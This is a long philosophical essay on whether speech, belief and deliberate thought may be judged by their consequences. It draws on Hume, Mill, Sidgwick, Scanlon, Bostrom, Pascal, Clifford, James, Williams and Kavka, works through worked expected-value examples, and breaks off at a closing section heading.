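# Judging speech and thought by their consequences, and the limits of treating thought as an action

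## What it means to judge speech or thought as an action

Speaking is an action, and so is much of thinking. Someone who warns a neighbour of a flood, promises to repay a loan or asserts that a bridge is safe does something by talking, and philosophers call an utterance considered as an action a *speech act*. Adding up a bill in one's head or trying to remember a name is a *mental action*, which is something a person does in thought on purpose, unlike having a tune come to mind unprompted. Both kinds of action have effects. The flood warning may save a life or start a panic, and adding up the bill takes time that could have been spent on something else.

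People ordinarily judge actions at least partly by their effects, and consequentialists hold that what is right depends only on how good the results are. Treating speech and thought as actions therefore seems to mean judging them by their effects too. This sounds close to common sense for speech, but it sounds odd for thought because most people think a belief should rest on evidence rather than usefulness, and because weighing the effects of a thought is itself thinking.

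### Two arguments that look alike

Knowing whether an utterance is true does not tell us what effects it has, or vice versa. Saying "The bank is short of cash" can start a run on the bank whether or not the statement is true.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume drew this line twice. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume complained that philosophers were forever trying to refute a hypothesis by pointing to its danger to religion and morality. An opinion that leads to absurdities is certainly false, he wrote, but he denied that danger proves anything of the kind. Three years later, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume supplied the other half. The truth of a proposition does not depend on whether it serves society, yet a man who publishes a theory that he himself admits to be pernicious in practice "has but a bad grace". Danger, then, is no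 evidence against a theory, and it may still be a reason to keep quiet about it. Written out, the two arguments are these:

> Believing P does harm. So P is false.
>
> Saying P does harm. So do not say P.

It is invalid to argue that P is false because believing it harms people, since a belief's effects on the people who hold it don't show whether it is true. Harm can be a reason not to say P, because that conclusion is about what to do. This second argument can still fail if the harm is imaginary or the good of speaking outweighs it, but anyone who rejects it has to dispute the harm or the weighing, rather than just call the argument a fallacy.

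Logicians call the invalid argument the *argumentum ad consequentiam*, or appeal to consequences. The website Fallacy Files sets out its form with the condition that the consequences are irrelevant to whether P is true. Consequences can be relevant when they follow from P itself. For example, if a fire in the kitchen would have set off the alarm, the alarm's silence is good evidence that there is no fire. The consequences of people believing P are usually irrelevant to whether P is true.

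In *And then you are left holding the baby!*, the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Garssen (2019) asked why anyone falls for the invalid form when it looks so weak in writing. In one of their examples, from a debate with the biologist Richard Dawkins, Wendy Wright, the head of a conservative Christian organisation, defended the existence of a loving creator on the ground that people who believe in one treat others with more respect. The fallacy is easy to spot there. It is harder to spot in their example of a doctor, an adherent of an alternative cancer therapy, who called it careless to say that cancer is mainly uncontrolled cell growth, because the theory robs patients of confidence in their powers of self-healing. As advice on how to talk to patients, this is a practical argument, and possibly a good one. As an argument about what cancer is, it is fallacious. The doctor also called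 the theory "untruthful", which favours the second reading, but many speakers never make clear which they mean. Phrases like "we should not see X as Y" allow this ambiguity, since they can mean either that X is not Y or that it is unwise to talk as if it were.

van Eemeren and Garssen then tested whether the ambiguity works. They gave 31 adult volunteers, none with any training in argumentation, 35 short invented dialogues and asked them to rate the last move in each from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one open case a speaker argued that the sun will probably never stop functioning, since otherwise life on earth would become impossible. In a disguised case, in a conversation about whether men are more rational than women, a speaker argued that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property because seeing it so would give men an advantage in job applications. Open fallacies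 scored 2.10 on average and disguised ones 3.13, against 5.58 for sound practical arguments. So the disguise helps by about a point and still does not get the argument past the middle of the scale. The sample is small, and the experimenters kept charged subjects out of the dialogues, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be in a real quarrel. Nor is it obvious that the extra point measures error. A respondent who took the remark about rationality as advice on how to talk was reading charitably, and on that reading the argument is fine.

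The experiment left out a second disguise for the fallacy, the word "absurd". Van Eemeren and Garssen imagine someone who rejects the theory of evolution because it would make apes our ancestors, which is "absurd". This argument has a legitimate form if "absurd" means false, but it is a fallacy if the word means horrible. Hume's own chapter imagines an opponent who rejects a doctrine about the will because it leads to positions that are "absurd and impious". Showing that those positions are false would refute the doctrine, but showing that they are impious would not.

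The wording of the invalid argument also obscures the difference between a belief and the thinking that may lead to it. A belief is a state. A woman who believes that her train leaves at nine goes on believing it while she is asleep or talking about something else. Thinking is an activity, which takes time and which she can begin, continue or break off. She can decide to work out 17 times 24, but she cannot decide that the answer will seem to her to be 400. Someone might therefore draw three different conclusions from "believing P does harm". The first, that P is false, does not follow. The second, that she should not believe P, is practical advice, but she may not be able to take it just by choosing to. The third, that she should not look into P, is advice she can certainly act on, whether or not she should.

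### Consequences of what?

Van Eemeren and Garssen's scheme for sound practical argument links effects to action with the premise that one should carry out an action if it leads to a good result of a certain kind. This premise is much too strong as a general principle, since an action can have one good result and ten bad ones. Consequentialism is the attempt to state the link properly, and its versions differ over which thing's consequences count.

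*Act consequentialism* applies the test to each act by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if it produces more good, once the bad is subtracted, than any other act open to the person at the time. On this view, lying to a frightened patient is right whenever it does the most good on balance, however small the margin. Truth can still matter, because a consequentialist can count results other than pleasure as good. Some hold that knowledge is good in itself or that false belief is bad in itself, so they see a reason against a successful deception even if it hurts nobody.

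*Rule consequentialism* applies the test to rules and then uses the rules to judge acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces it to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that we should frame the rule for the good of mankind and then let the rule alone shape our practice. Most rule consequentialists ask what would happen if people generally accepted a rule permitting the act, rather than what would happen if everybody did it. The second test would make it wrong to remain childless, because the species would die out if everybody did. If people accepted a rule that allowed lying whenever a lie seemed likely to do good, they would often misjudge, and everyone who knew of the rule would trust everyone else a little less. A lie can therefore be wrong even when it would have done good.

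Act consequentialists find this convoluted. They ask why other people's mistakes should make my lie wrong if I know that I am not mistaken. The usual reply is that it is arrogant to think oneself less prone to error than others. This has some force, since it is not rare for people to feel sure that their own lie is the justified one. It has less force against someone who really does know that she is not mistaken, because she can say that she would let anyone else in her position lie too.

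*Global consequentialism* judges anything directly by its consequences. Hilary Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, defends a careful version that applies this test to every type of thing we can properly call right or wrong, including acts, decision procedures, character traits, motives and public moral codes. This extension makes it possible to judge thought by its consequences. An act consequentialist can judge the act of investigating a rumour, but not whether a belief is right, because a belief is not an act.

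A common objection to global consequentialism is that its verdicts conflict. Suppose the best character for a certain man to have is a deep honesty that never calculates the consequences, and that once in his life it leads him to tell a truth he would have done better to withhold. The global consequentialist must call the character right and the act wrong, although the man could not have had one without the other. Greaves thinks her view survives this objection, and one can accept both verdicts as long as nobody treats them as a single instruction. McElwee, in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, raises a more basic doubt about whether the test should apply to anything other than actions, and notes that some consequentialists have applied it even to climates and eye colours. It is hard to see what "the right climate" could mean beyond "the climate with the best effects". Beliefs fall between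 actions and eye colours, because people don't choose beliefs as they choose sentences, but have more influence over their beliefs than over their eye colour.

### Criterion and procedure

All of this concerns the *criterion*, which states what makes a choice right, rather than the *procedure*, which is the way a person actually chooses. Brad Hooker observes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that it is natural to suppose the two go together, so that someone who accepts that the best act is the right one will presumably choose by calculating which act is best.

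Most consequentialists have denied that judging acts by their consequences requires people to calculate those consequences before each act. Jeremy Bentham, who invented a calculus of pleasures and pains, did not expect anyone to run through it before every moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but the golfer does not solve equations before swinging. It also gives the example of stock investments, which are good or bad according to their total return, although an investor who tries to pick the stocks with the highest return may well do worse than one who buys an index fund and stops thinking about it. Similarly, a doctor might do the most good by telling patients the truth out of habit, because asking each time whether a lie would be better takes time and she would sometimes get the answer wrong.

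It seems consistent for a theory to advise people not to consult it, though opponents have called this self-refuting. People can meet a standard more often by not aiming at it, and they can still use it to choose between habits or revise one that has stopped serving them. Hooker raises a subtler worry in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agreeing that consequentialists should recommend a procedure made up mostly of rules, but thinking it can be problematic to do so and then give rules no place in the criterion. If the doctor learns to treat truthfulness as binding, then on the one occasion when a lie would have helped, the act consequentialist has to tell her that she did wrong by doing as she was taught.

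### Putting numbers on a rumour

Nobody knows all the results of an act beforehand. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills him. If only actual results count, Alice acted wrongly. Many consequentialists prefer to judge by the results one could expect, and the usual measure is *expected value*: list the possible outcomes of an act, multiply the value of each by its probability given the act, and add up. In symbols, where *a* is an act and *o* ranges over its possible outcomes,

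EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

Suppose a woman hears that the factory where her friend works is going to close, and she thinks the news is 70 per cent likely to be true. If she tells him and it is true, he starts looking for work early, which is 10 points better on some scale than if she had said nothing. If it is false, he has a miserable month and turns down a promotion, which is 15 points worse than if she had said nothing.

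> Pass it on: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 7 − 4.5 = 2.5
>
> Keep quiet: 0

She should tell him, by a modest margin. But if the friend were a man who would sell his house in a hurry, the harm from a false alarm would be 30. The value of telling him would then be 7 − 9 = −2, and she should keep quiet. The probability that the factory will close would still be 0.7, because his rashness has no bearing on the factory. Someone who concluded from his rashness that the factory was likely to stay open would be committing the fallacy that Hume complained of.

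### Accurate beliefs and reached goals

The probabilities and values in that sum correspond to two meanings of rationality. *Epistemic rationality* is having accurate beliefs, which in practice means basing one's confidence on the evidence. *Instrumental rationality* is achieving one's goals, whatever they are.

They mostly agree. In the version where a false alarm has a value of −15, suppose the woman cannot bear the thought of the closure and talks herself into lowering its probability from 70 per cent to 30. She then calculates the value of telling her friend as 3 − 10.5 = −7.5, and says nothing. On the evidence she had, telling him was worth 2.5, so letting her wishes influence her belief led her to a worse choice by her own standards.

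A belief's truth and its usefulness can diverge when the belief has effects apart from any decision it informs. A man may sleep better for believing that his estranged brother has forgiven him, even if his brother has not. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, describes this problem in terms of a *map*, meaning a person's or a group's description of the world, and the *territory*, meaning the world itself. Someone who appeals to consequences is asking people to make their map less accurate in order to improve the territory. People who agree may end up believing something false, but refusing may hurt them.

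The forum's definition, however, covers arguments against *saying* something as well as arguments against believing it, and the case of saying is less clear. The woman who keeps the rumour to herself still has accurate beliefs, but her friend's are less accurate, and if everybody in the town keeps quiet for equally kind reasons, the whole town's beliefs are less accurate. This was roughly the issue in Jessica Taylor's *dialogue on appeals to consequences* and Jeff Kaufman's reply, *Appeals to Consequences* (2019).

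That leaves three questions. May we judge speech by its effects, given that hearers rely on speakers to tell them what is true, whether or not it helps? May we judge thought by its effects, when people can't simply choose what they believe? And what happens when someone sets out to judge every action, given that judging is itself thinking that has consequences and would have to be judged too?

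## Speech and its effects, 1859 to 2011

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the best-known defence of free speech in English, argues that people do better where discussion is free. Mill was a utilitarian, a consequentialist who holds that happiness is what makes results good, and he declined to rely on any abstract right to speak.

Someone who silences an opinion may be silencing a truth, or an error that contains some truth. Even if the accepted opinion is entirely true, people who never hear it attacked come to hold it as a prejudice and eventually forget what it means. On the Victorian Web, the philosopher C. L. Ten distinguishes the benefit of having true beliefs from the benefit of having good grounds for them, which fallible people can't have if nobody may object. A juror who hears only the prosecution may reach the right verdict but has little reason to trust it.

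Mill also answered people who want to protect a belief because it is useful. He wrote that whether a belief is useful is itself a matter of opinion, and needs discussion as much as the belief does. He added that nobody can properly discuss a belief's usefulness while forbidden to discuss its truth, because its truth is part of its usefulness.

### The corn dealer's house

Mill allowed the state to punish some speech. In his example, the press may freely circulate the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a man who voices it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. There, the same words amount to "a positive instigation to some mischievous act". The mob can act on them immediately, while a newspaper reader has time to cool down and hear the dealers' reply.

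The exception is narrow. *The tweet police*, a column in The Spectator, notes that Mill did not say the state could punish an agitator for libelling the dealers or for stirring up hatred of them. Yet the newspaper article might hurt a dealer more than the mob does, if his customers read it and leave him. Jacobson (2000) complains that writers who attribute a "harm principle" to Mill typically treat any harm as a reason to interfere, and on that reading there would be a reason to interfere with the article too.

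*Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes for a 2012 course in the philosophy of law, raises two doubts about defending speech by its results. First, it is an empirical question whether suppressing a claim hides the truth more often than it helps it, and the answer may differ for claims we know to be false. Second, true statements are not always good for people, as with military secrets. Even where free discussion spreads the truth, some other good, such as security, could outweigh this in a particular case. Mill's argument therefore gives speech no absolute protection, which some readers will consider a strength.

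### Sidgwick's secret

If we judge whether to suppress an opinion by the consequences, we should judge whether to voice one in the same way, including the opinion that consequences are what matter. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian of the generation after Mill, applied this reasoning in *The Methods of Ethics*, in passages collected in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*. He began with the ordinary rules against lying and breaking promises, which do a great deal of good. Some people, such as those with unusually good judgement, could do still more good by making exceptions. But if they announced the exceptions, people with worse judgement would make them too, and the rules would weaken. He concluded that it may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. It may even be right to do something in secret that would be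 wrong to do in public.

Sidgwick held that secrecy can make an act right, but he admitted that this opinion was paradoxical and that most people reject it. He thought there were strong utilitarian reasons for them to go on rejecting it. In a book that went through seven editions, he concluded that utilitarians should keep fairly quiet about the opinion.

Peter Singer applied the point to charity in *One World* (2002). He argued that if people in rich countries ought to give away a great deal, but telling them so makes them careless about morality in general and no more generous, then we ought to advocate something less demanding.

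If he recommends giving away a tenth of one's income, a reader who knows his view cannot tell whether he thinks we owe a tenth or merely thinks that figure is the most likely to raise money. If he would recommend a tenth in either case, his recommendation is no evidence about what we owe. Similarly, a consequentialist's assurance that consequentialists keep their promises is no evidence that they do, since he would give it whether or not it was true, as long as giving it did good.

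The philosopher Bernard Williams condemned Sidgwick's position as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend it in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They accept that the position seems to follow from consequentialism, and think it helps explain how we can accept the theory while disapproving of some of its implications. They acknowledge that it conflicts with the idea of morality held by Kant, Rawls and Hooker, among others. The objection is most serious for those who think the followers of a morality must be able to share it openly.

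For anyone else, Hume's distinction means that the untrustworthiness of consequentialists is no evidence that consequentialism is false. Their untrustworthiness does show that the theory has a practical drawback, because advice does less good when hearers discount it, and a consequentialist has to count that loss like any other. He may well find that candour is the best policy, but announcing this will convince few people, since he would make the same announcement if he had decided on secrecy.

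### Three layers of an utterance

To judge an utterance by its effects, one must decide where the utterance stops and the effects begin. J. L. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), distinguished three acts that a speaker normally performs at once. Someone who shouts "Corn dealers are starving the poor" outside a corn dealer's house would normally perform all three.

- The *locutionary act* is saying those words with that meaning.
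- The *illocutionary act* is what the speaker does in saying them. Here he accuses the dealers, and perhaps urges the crowd on.
- The *perlocutionary act* is what he brings about by saying them. He enrages the crowd, or gets the door broken down.

In the newspaper, the locutionary act is much the same, but the writer only accuses, and the effect is that some readers buy their corn elsewhere. A speaker can also perform several illocutionary acts with one utterance. In Wilson's review of *How to Do Things with Words, Second Edition*, a diner who says "There is a fly in my soup" may be describing the soup, complaining about it and berating the waiter. If the waiter then brings another bowl, that is a perlocutionary effect.

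A consequentialist judges the first two layers by the third, and by any effects that don't depend on anyone understanding the words, such as an avalanche started by a shout. The speaker chooses his words and whether to say them as an accusation or a call to arms, but he doesn't choose the crowd's fury in the same way. The middle layer matters because so many of the effects depend on it. Someone is more likely to wait for me in the rain if I say "I'll be there at six" as a promise than if I say it as a guess.

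### Harm done by persuading

In 1972 the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that some of the effects of speech should not count, at least when a state is deciding what to forbid. His article *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* contains a rule that he called the Millian Principle. It excludes two kinds of harm from the reasons a state may give for a legal restriction:

- harm that consists in hearers' coming to have false beliefs because of what someone said;
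- harm that follows because the speaker led people to believe that a harmful act was worth performing.

The rule limits the reasons for restricting speech rather than protecting a class of utterances. A council may stop a loudspeaker van from touring the streets at three in the morning because it wakes people up, but not because people might believe what they hear.

Scanlon argued that a government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. He held that an autonomous person decides for herself what to believe and which reasons to act on, so she could not give the state a right to keep arguments from her because they might convince her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* classes this as a side-constraint, a limit on how the state may pursue good results rather than one more good to weigh.

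The principle depends on how an utterance produces its effect. Someone who persuades a friend to rob a bank gives him what the friend takes to be good reasons, while someone who tells him the combination of the safe gives him the means. The state may cite the robbery as a reason for punishing the second speaker but not the first. The line is sometimes hard to draw. The MIT notes give the example of a speaker who describes a bank's lax security, which is both a reason to rob that bank and a help in doing it. Mill's example of the mob is also difficult. If the orator convinces the crowd by argument that the dealer deserves to have his house wrecked, the damage seems to be harm of the second excluded kind, although Mill would have let the state punish the orator.

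The principle does worse with advertising. Suppose a company sells sugar water as a cure for diabetes, and customers who believe the advertisement stop taking insulin. Their false belief is a harm of the first kind, and their illness is a harm of the second kind, because the advertisement led them to think that changing treatments was worth doing. The principle excludes both, so a state would have almost no grounds for banning the advertisement, though most people would think the customers' illness an excellent reason to ban it. Scanlon allowed that citizens might consent to let the state protect them from false information, if the consent was real and they could review the arrangement. This might cover a scheme that customers had joined, but it does not obviously cover an ordinary law against false advertising, which applies whether or not they have agreed to it.

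By 1979 Scanlon had changed his approach. In *Freedom of expression and categories of expression*, reprinted in 2003, he asked what could justify a right that limits what a state may do even for good reasons. He looked for the answer in the interests of speakers, audiences and third parties. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) explained that he had abandoned the earlier argument because it was "implausibly broad". He still held that a government may not restrict political speech on the ground that it will give citizens false beliefs, but now because a government with this power would threaten people's important interest in making up their own minds about politics. A power to punish false advertising may threaten no such interest, and may even help customers decide.

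This makes effects relevant again, but Scanlon weighs the effects of giving a government a power. He can admit that one false political speech may do more harm than one false advertisement and still protect the speech, because officials who could stop it could also stop others. Godfrey-Smith (2026) still draws on Scanlon's original argument in discussing wide tolerance of expression, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

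### True statements that do damage

Scanlon's advertisement problem concerns falsehoods. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the harm that true statements can do. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished many types. In a *data hazard*, specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In an *idea hazard*, a general idea is dangerous even without the details. In an *attention hazard*, the danger comes from pointing out already available information to people who would have overlooked it.

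Scanlon's principle allows the state to restrict publication of the virus's sequence because the sequence supplies the means to cause an epidemic, without persuading anyone that one would be worthwhile. Scanlon had already allowed the restriction of a recipe for nerve gas on that ground. Attention hazards are more difficult. Suppose a newspaper reports that a city's reservoir is unguarded, which anyone could have found out by walking past. The report may give some reader the thought that poisoning it is worth a try. If that counts as leading him to believe so, the state may not cite the harm as a reason to restrict the report. A sensible editor would still consider the harm before printing the story. She can consistently do so while opposing a law that would stop her, because Scanlon's principle limits the reasons a state may cite but not what speakers may consider.

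The editor then has a problem like Sidgwick's. She can't explain exactly what she left out and why without printing it, but if she says nothing, her readers have to trust her, because they would see the same silence if she were covering up for the water company. Bostrom's classification helps her recognise the danger, but not decide how much weight to give it against the chance that a public report would get the reservoir guarded.

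### One storm warning, and a year of them

It is easy to leave out trust when adding up the effects of a single statement. Suppose a harbour master issues storm warnings to 100 fishing boats. A boat that stays in port loses a day's catch, worth 1 point, and a boat that goes out and meets a storm loses 10 points. On 20 days a year the chance of a storm is 20 per cent, and on 5 days a storm is certain.

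When he honestly reports the chance of a storm on a doubtful day, 40 boats stay in and 60 go out. Those 60 are making a mistake, since going out loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average and staying in loses 1. If he tells them flatly that a storm is coming and they believe him, all 100 stay in.

> One exaggerated warning: 60 × (2 − 1) = +60

If only that day's effects count, he should exaggerate. But if he exaggerates on every doubtful day, the skippers hear "A storm is coming" 25 times a year, and on average a storm arrives 9 times, on the 5 certain days and 4 of the doubtful ones. They learn that the words mean a 36 per cent chance. If the number of boats staying in rises evenly from 40 to 100 as the chance rises from 20 to 100 per cent, 52 boats stay in after each warning. That is 12 more than an honest report would keep in on a doubtful day, and 48 fewer than an honest warning would keep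 in on a certain one.

> Doubtful days: 20 × 12 × (2 − 1) = +240
>
> Certain days: 5 × 48 × (10 − 1) = −2,160
>
> The policy over a year: −1,920

An act consequentialist will correctly reply that the first sum was incomplete, because lost trust is also a consequence of the warning. Even one exaggeration a year does more harm than good if the skippers know about it. The words then mean a chance of about 87 per cent, 90 boats stay in when their skippers hear them, and the year's balance is 50 − 450 = −400. The exaggeration is justified only if it doesn't change the skippers' trust, so the harbour master has to keep it secret or save it for crews who will never hear him again.

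He could instead commit to reporting the chance as he sees it, whatever he expects the boats to do. He would choose this policy for its effects, but it would work only if he did not reconsider it whenever the weather looked uncertain. People who favour rules against appealing to consequences in a discussion want everyone in it to show similar restraint.

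## Believing and thinking on purpose, from Pascal onwards

A harbour master can choose what to tell the skippers, but he may not be able to choose what to believe about the weather. If he can't, there is little point in advising him to believe whatever would do the most good. How far consequences can guide our thinking therefore depends on how much of it we can do on purpose.

### The wager

The best-known argument for believing something because it pays comes from the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, in *Pensées*, a collection of notes that appeared in 1670, after his death. Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists. He also held that we have to bet one way or the other, since we are already living our lives, and declining to bet on God amounts to betting against him. Someone who bets on God and is right gains an eternity of happiness. Someone who bets on God and is wrong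 loses at most some worldly pleasures. If *p* is the probability that God exists and *c* is the cost of a religious life, the expected values are:

> Believe: *p* × ∞ − *c* = ∞
>
> Do not believe: some finite amount

Believing is the better bet as long as *p* is above zero and *c* is finite. Pascal considered the objection that the believer gives up something certain for an uncertain prize, and answered that every gambler does the same.

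But because the prize is infinite, any chance of winning it has infinite expected value. A man who stays in bed on Sundays still has some chance of converting later, so the calculation does not favour going to church over staying in bed. The argument also works equally well for any other religion that promises eternal happiness.

Whatever its faults, Pascal's argument does not commit the fallacy that Hume complained of, because Pascal never infers that God exists from the benefits of believing it. He only recommends the belief. His imagined opponent accepts the recommendation but protests that he is "so made" that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to act as if he believed, by taking holy water and having masses said, because this will in time bring him to believe and dull his cleverness. The opponent says that this is just what he is afraid of. Pascal asks what he has to lose, and a man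 who values his own judgement could answer that he would lose some of it.

Pascal's advice is to go to church, and the belief is supposed to follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* calls this *indirect voluntary control* and compares it to playing a song on an unfamiliar instrument, which people can't do just by choosing to but can work towards by taking lessons.

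### The shipowner and the genuine option

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself into a belief. He is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea, and he has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms, trusts in Providence, and puts aside his suspicions of the builders, until he sincerely believes that it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because he had "no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thought the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though he would not have been found out.

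Clifford blamed the man for believing the ship was sound, as well as for sending her. He agreed that the man had a duty to inspect her whatever he believed, but he thought that someone who is already convinced, or wants to be, can't investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. He also thought that the damage spreads, because a man who believes what he likes becomes credulous, and his neighbours learn that they can tell him what he likes to hear. Clifford compared this to theft, where the lost property may matter less than society becoming a den of thieves. He concluded that it is always wrong, for anyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

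The argument about credulity is consequentialist, like the harbour master's sum over a year of warnings. It supports a general habit of caution better than it supports a rule with no exceptions, because a dying woman who believes without evidence that her son is on his way home will probably not make her neighbours dishonest.

In a history of the essay, Bivona, in *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*, describes the controversy it caused and the reply that the American philosopher William James made twenty years later. James, in *The Will to Believe* (1897), argued that our feelings may decide some questions that evidence can't. He limited this to what he called *genuine options*, choices between two hypotheses that meet these conditions:

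- The option is *living*, meaning that the person could seriously come to believe either hypothesis. Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a set of teaching notes, gives the Greek gods and an elephant in the hallway as hypotheses that are dead for most of us, and adds that our feelings are powerless to make us believe them.
- It is *forced*, meaning that there is no third course. Someone who is asked to jump like a rabbit or quack like a duck can refuse to do either.
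- It is *momentous*, meaning that a lot depends on it or the chance will not come again.

James thought religious belief met these conditions for many of his listeners. A person who waits for proof avoids the risk of error but may miss a truth, and James saw no reason to always put avoiding error first. He also pointed to cases where believing something helps make it true, such as when our confidence that a stranger will like us makes us likeable.

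Clifford had an answer, since he allowed that it is often our duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief. A woman who has to accept or refuse a marriage proposal can accept because happiness seems likely, without persuading herself that it is certain. James left less room for this. In a passage reproduced in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*, he held that a willingness to act irrevocably is, for practical purposes, belief. If he is right, Clifford's rule would forbid many sensible marriages. The rule would permit them if belief is something more than willingness to act, as long as the couple are honest about the odds.

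### Believing at will

Bernard Williams, the critic of Sidgwick's secrecy, thought that Pascal's opponent was up against more than a quirk of his own psychology. Most people can't blush at will, but we can imagine someone who blushes as easily as he holds his breath. Williams (1973), in *Deciding to believe*, argued that nobody could believe like that:

1. If I could acquire a belief at will, I could acquire it whether or not it was true.
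2. To regard something as a belief of mine is to take it to be true.
3. So I could not knowingly regard something as my belief and also know that I had acquired it at will.
4. So every time I managed it, I would have to think that I had not.
5. But if I had this ability, I would know that I had it, and I could not know this if I had to deny every instance.

Harvard University's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, collects objections. People who claim only that we can choose what to believe when the evidence leaves a question open would reject the first step. *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* argues from such cases, in which a person feels drawn both to believe something and to suspend judgement, but compelled to do neither. The last step also looks doubtful, because I know that I can forget things even though I can never catch myself having forgotten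 a particular thing. The handout replies that forgetting isn't an action, and that we ordinarily know what we can do by knowing what we are doing.

The main counterexample comes from Jonathan Bennett, who agreed that belief is involuntary but thought that Williams had failed to show why. In *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, Bennett asked whether someone could acquire a belief as immediately as she raises her arm, because she saw an advantage in having it. He imagined a community called Credam whose members occasionally do this. A Credamite thinks that it would be good to believe something, wills himself to believe it, and forgets how he came by the belief. This works only for beliefs he already had some evidence for. If a friend later tells him what he did, he either doesn't believe the friend or loses the belief he willed. Yet every Credamite knows that he sometimes does this, just as people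 know that they forget things, so the fifth step fails.

Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, denies that the Credamites' shorter route to belief makes believing voluntary, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's distinction might suggest that they have direct control where the rest of us have only indirect control. If I could make soup simply by deciding that there should be soup, making it would be easier but no more voluntary, because it is already as voluntary as it could be. Likewise, the Credamites have an easy way of making themselves believe, which is an action the rest of us perform by going to mass or looking for evidence, but the believing that results is no more an action for them than it is for us.

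Her explanation is based on what a person has to answer for. If you ask why I'm raising my hand, I can answer by pointing to some good it will do, but if you ask why I believe the butler did it, I have to point to something that bears on whether he did. If I reply that the belief helps me sleep, I've explained why I might be glad to have it, but I haven't answered your question.

Oya (2018), in *W. K. Clifford and William James on Doxastic Norms*, points out that both Clifford and James assumed we can sometimes decide what to believe, and concludes that without this assumption there are no norms, moral or otherwise, for forming beliefs. That conclusion seems too strong. We can judge Clifford's shipowner for not calling in a surveyor and for choosing to push his doubts away, even if he couldn't simply stop believing. Without the assumption, though, it is harder to defend Clifford's rule as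 one that applies to everyone, since it also covers a man who is credulous by nature and has never stifled a doubt.

### A million dollars for an intention

Intentions look more like actions than beliefs do, and deciding to do something seems to be up to us if anything is. In 1983 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that casts doubt on this. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable machine will detect whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and if you are paid, you will have the money hours before you are due to drink.

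Suppose you would give $10,000 to avoid the illness. The offer looks wonderful, because even if you went through with it you would be $990,000 better off. But consider the choice as it will stand in the afternoon, when the billionaire has either paid you or not:

> Drink: −$10,000
>
> Pour it away: $0

Pouring it away is better by $10,000 in either case, and you can work this out before midnight. You therefore expect to pour it away, and it is hard to see how you could intend to do something you fully expect not to do. The million dollars is an excellent reason to have the intention, but to form it you need a reason to drink, and the money doesn't give you one.

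You could give yourself a reason to drink the toxin by signing a contract tonight that costs you $20,000 if you don't. In the afternoon, drinking would then be better than losing the money, so you would have no trouble intending to do it. Kavka's rules forbid such arrangements, along with hypnosis. But the contract works by changing the consequences of not drinking, which confirms that an intention to do something depends on reasons for doing it.

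The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with this diagnosis. He argued that a rational person can adopt a plan because the plan as a whole is better for her, and then carry it out, including the drinking. Someone who could do this would collect the million, just as a harbour master who can stick to honest reporting keeps the skippers' trust. But the harbour master's honesty on a doubtful day helps to preserve trust that he will need later, while the drinker gets nothing for her day of illness that she doesn't already have.

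Belief works similarly. Suppose the billionaire will pay me to believe that the lights are on in my office. I can't believe it for the money, but I can go to the office and turn them on, as Hieronymi suggests, borrowing an example from Richard Feldman. The money gives me a reason to flip the switch, but my reason to believe the lights are on is that I can see them.

Philosophers distinguish reasons that bear on a belief's *content*, by showing that it is true or likely, from reasons for *having* the belief, such as a reward or a good night's sleep. They often call the second kind "the wrong kind of reason". Some say a reward is a genuine reason to believe, though it can't directly move us to believe. Others say it is only a reason to bring the belief about. Both groups can agree that I should press the switch.

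The distinction limits how a consequentialist can apply her theory to herself. Under Greaves's global consequentialism, a belief can be right because it has good effects, but a person who accepts this can't adopt the belief for that reason. She can only arrange her life so that she is likely to come to hold it. Her difficulty is worse than that of an investor who does better by not chasing returns, since he could still chase them if he wanted to.

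### Do thoughts simply arrive?

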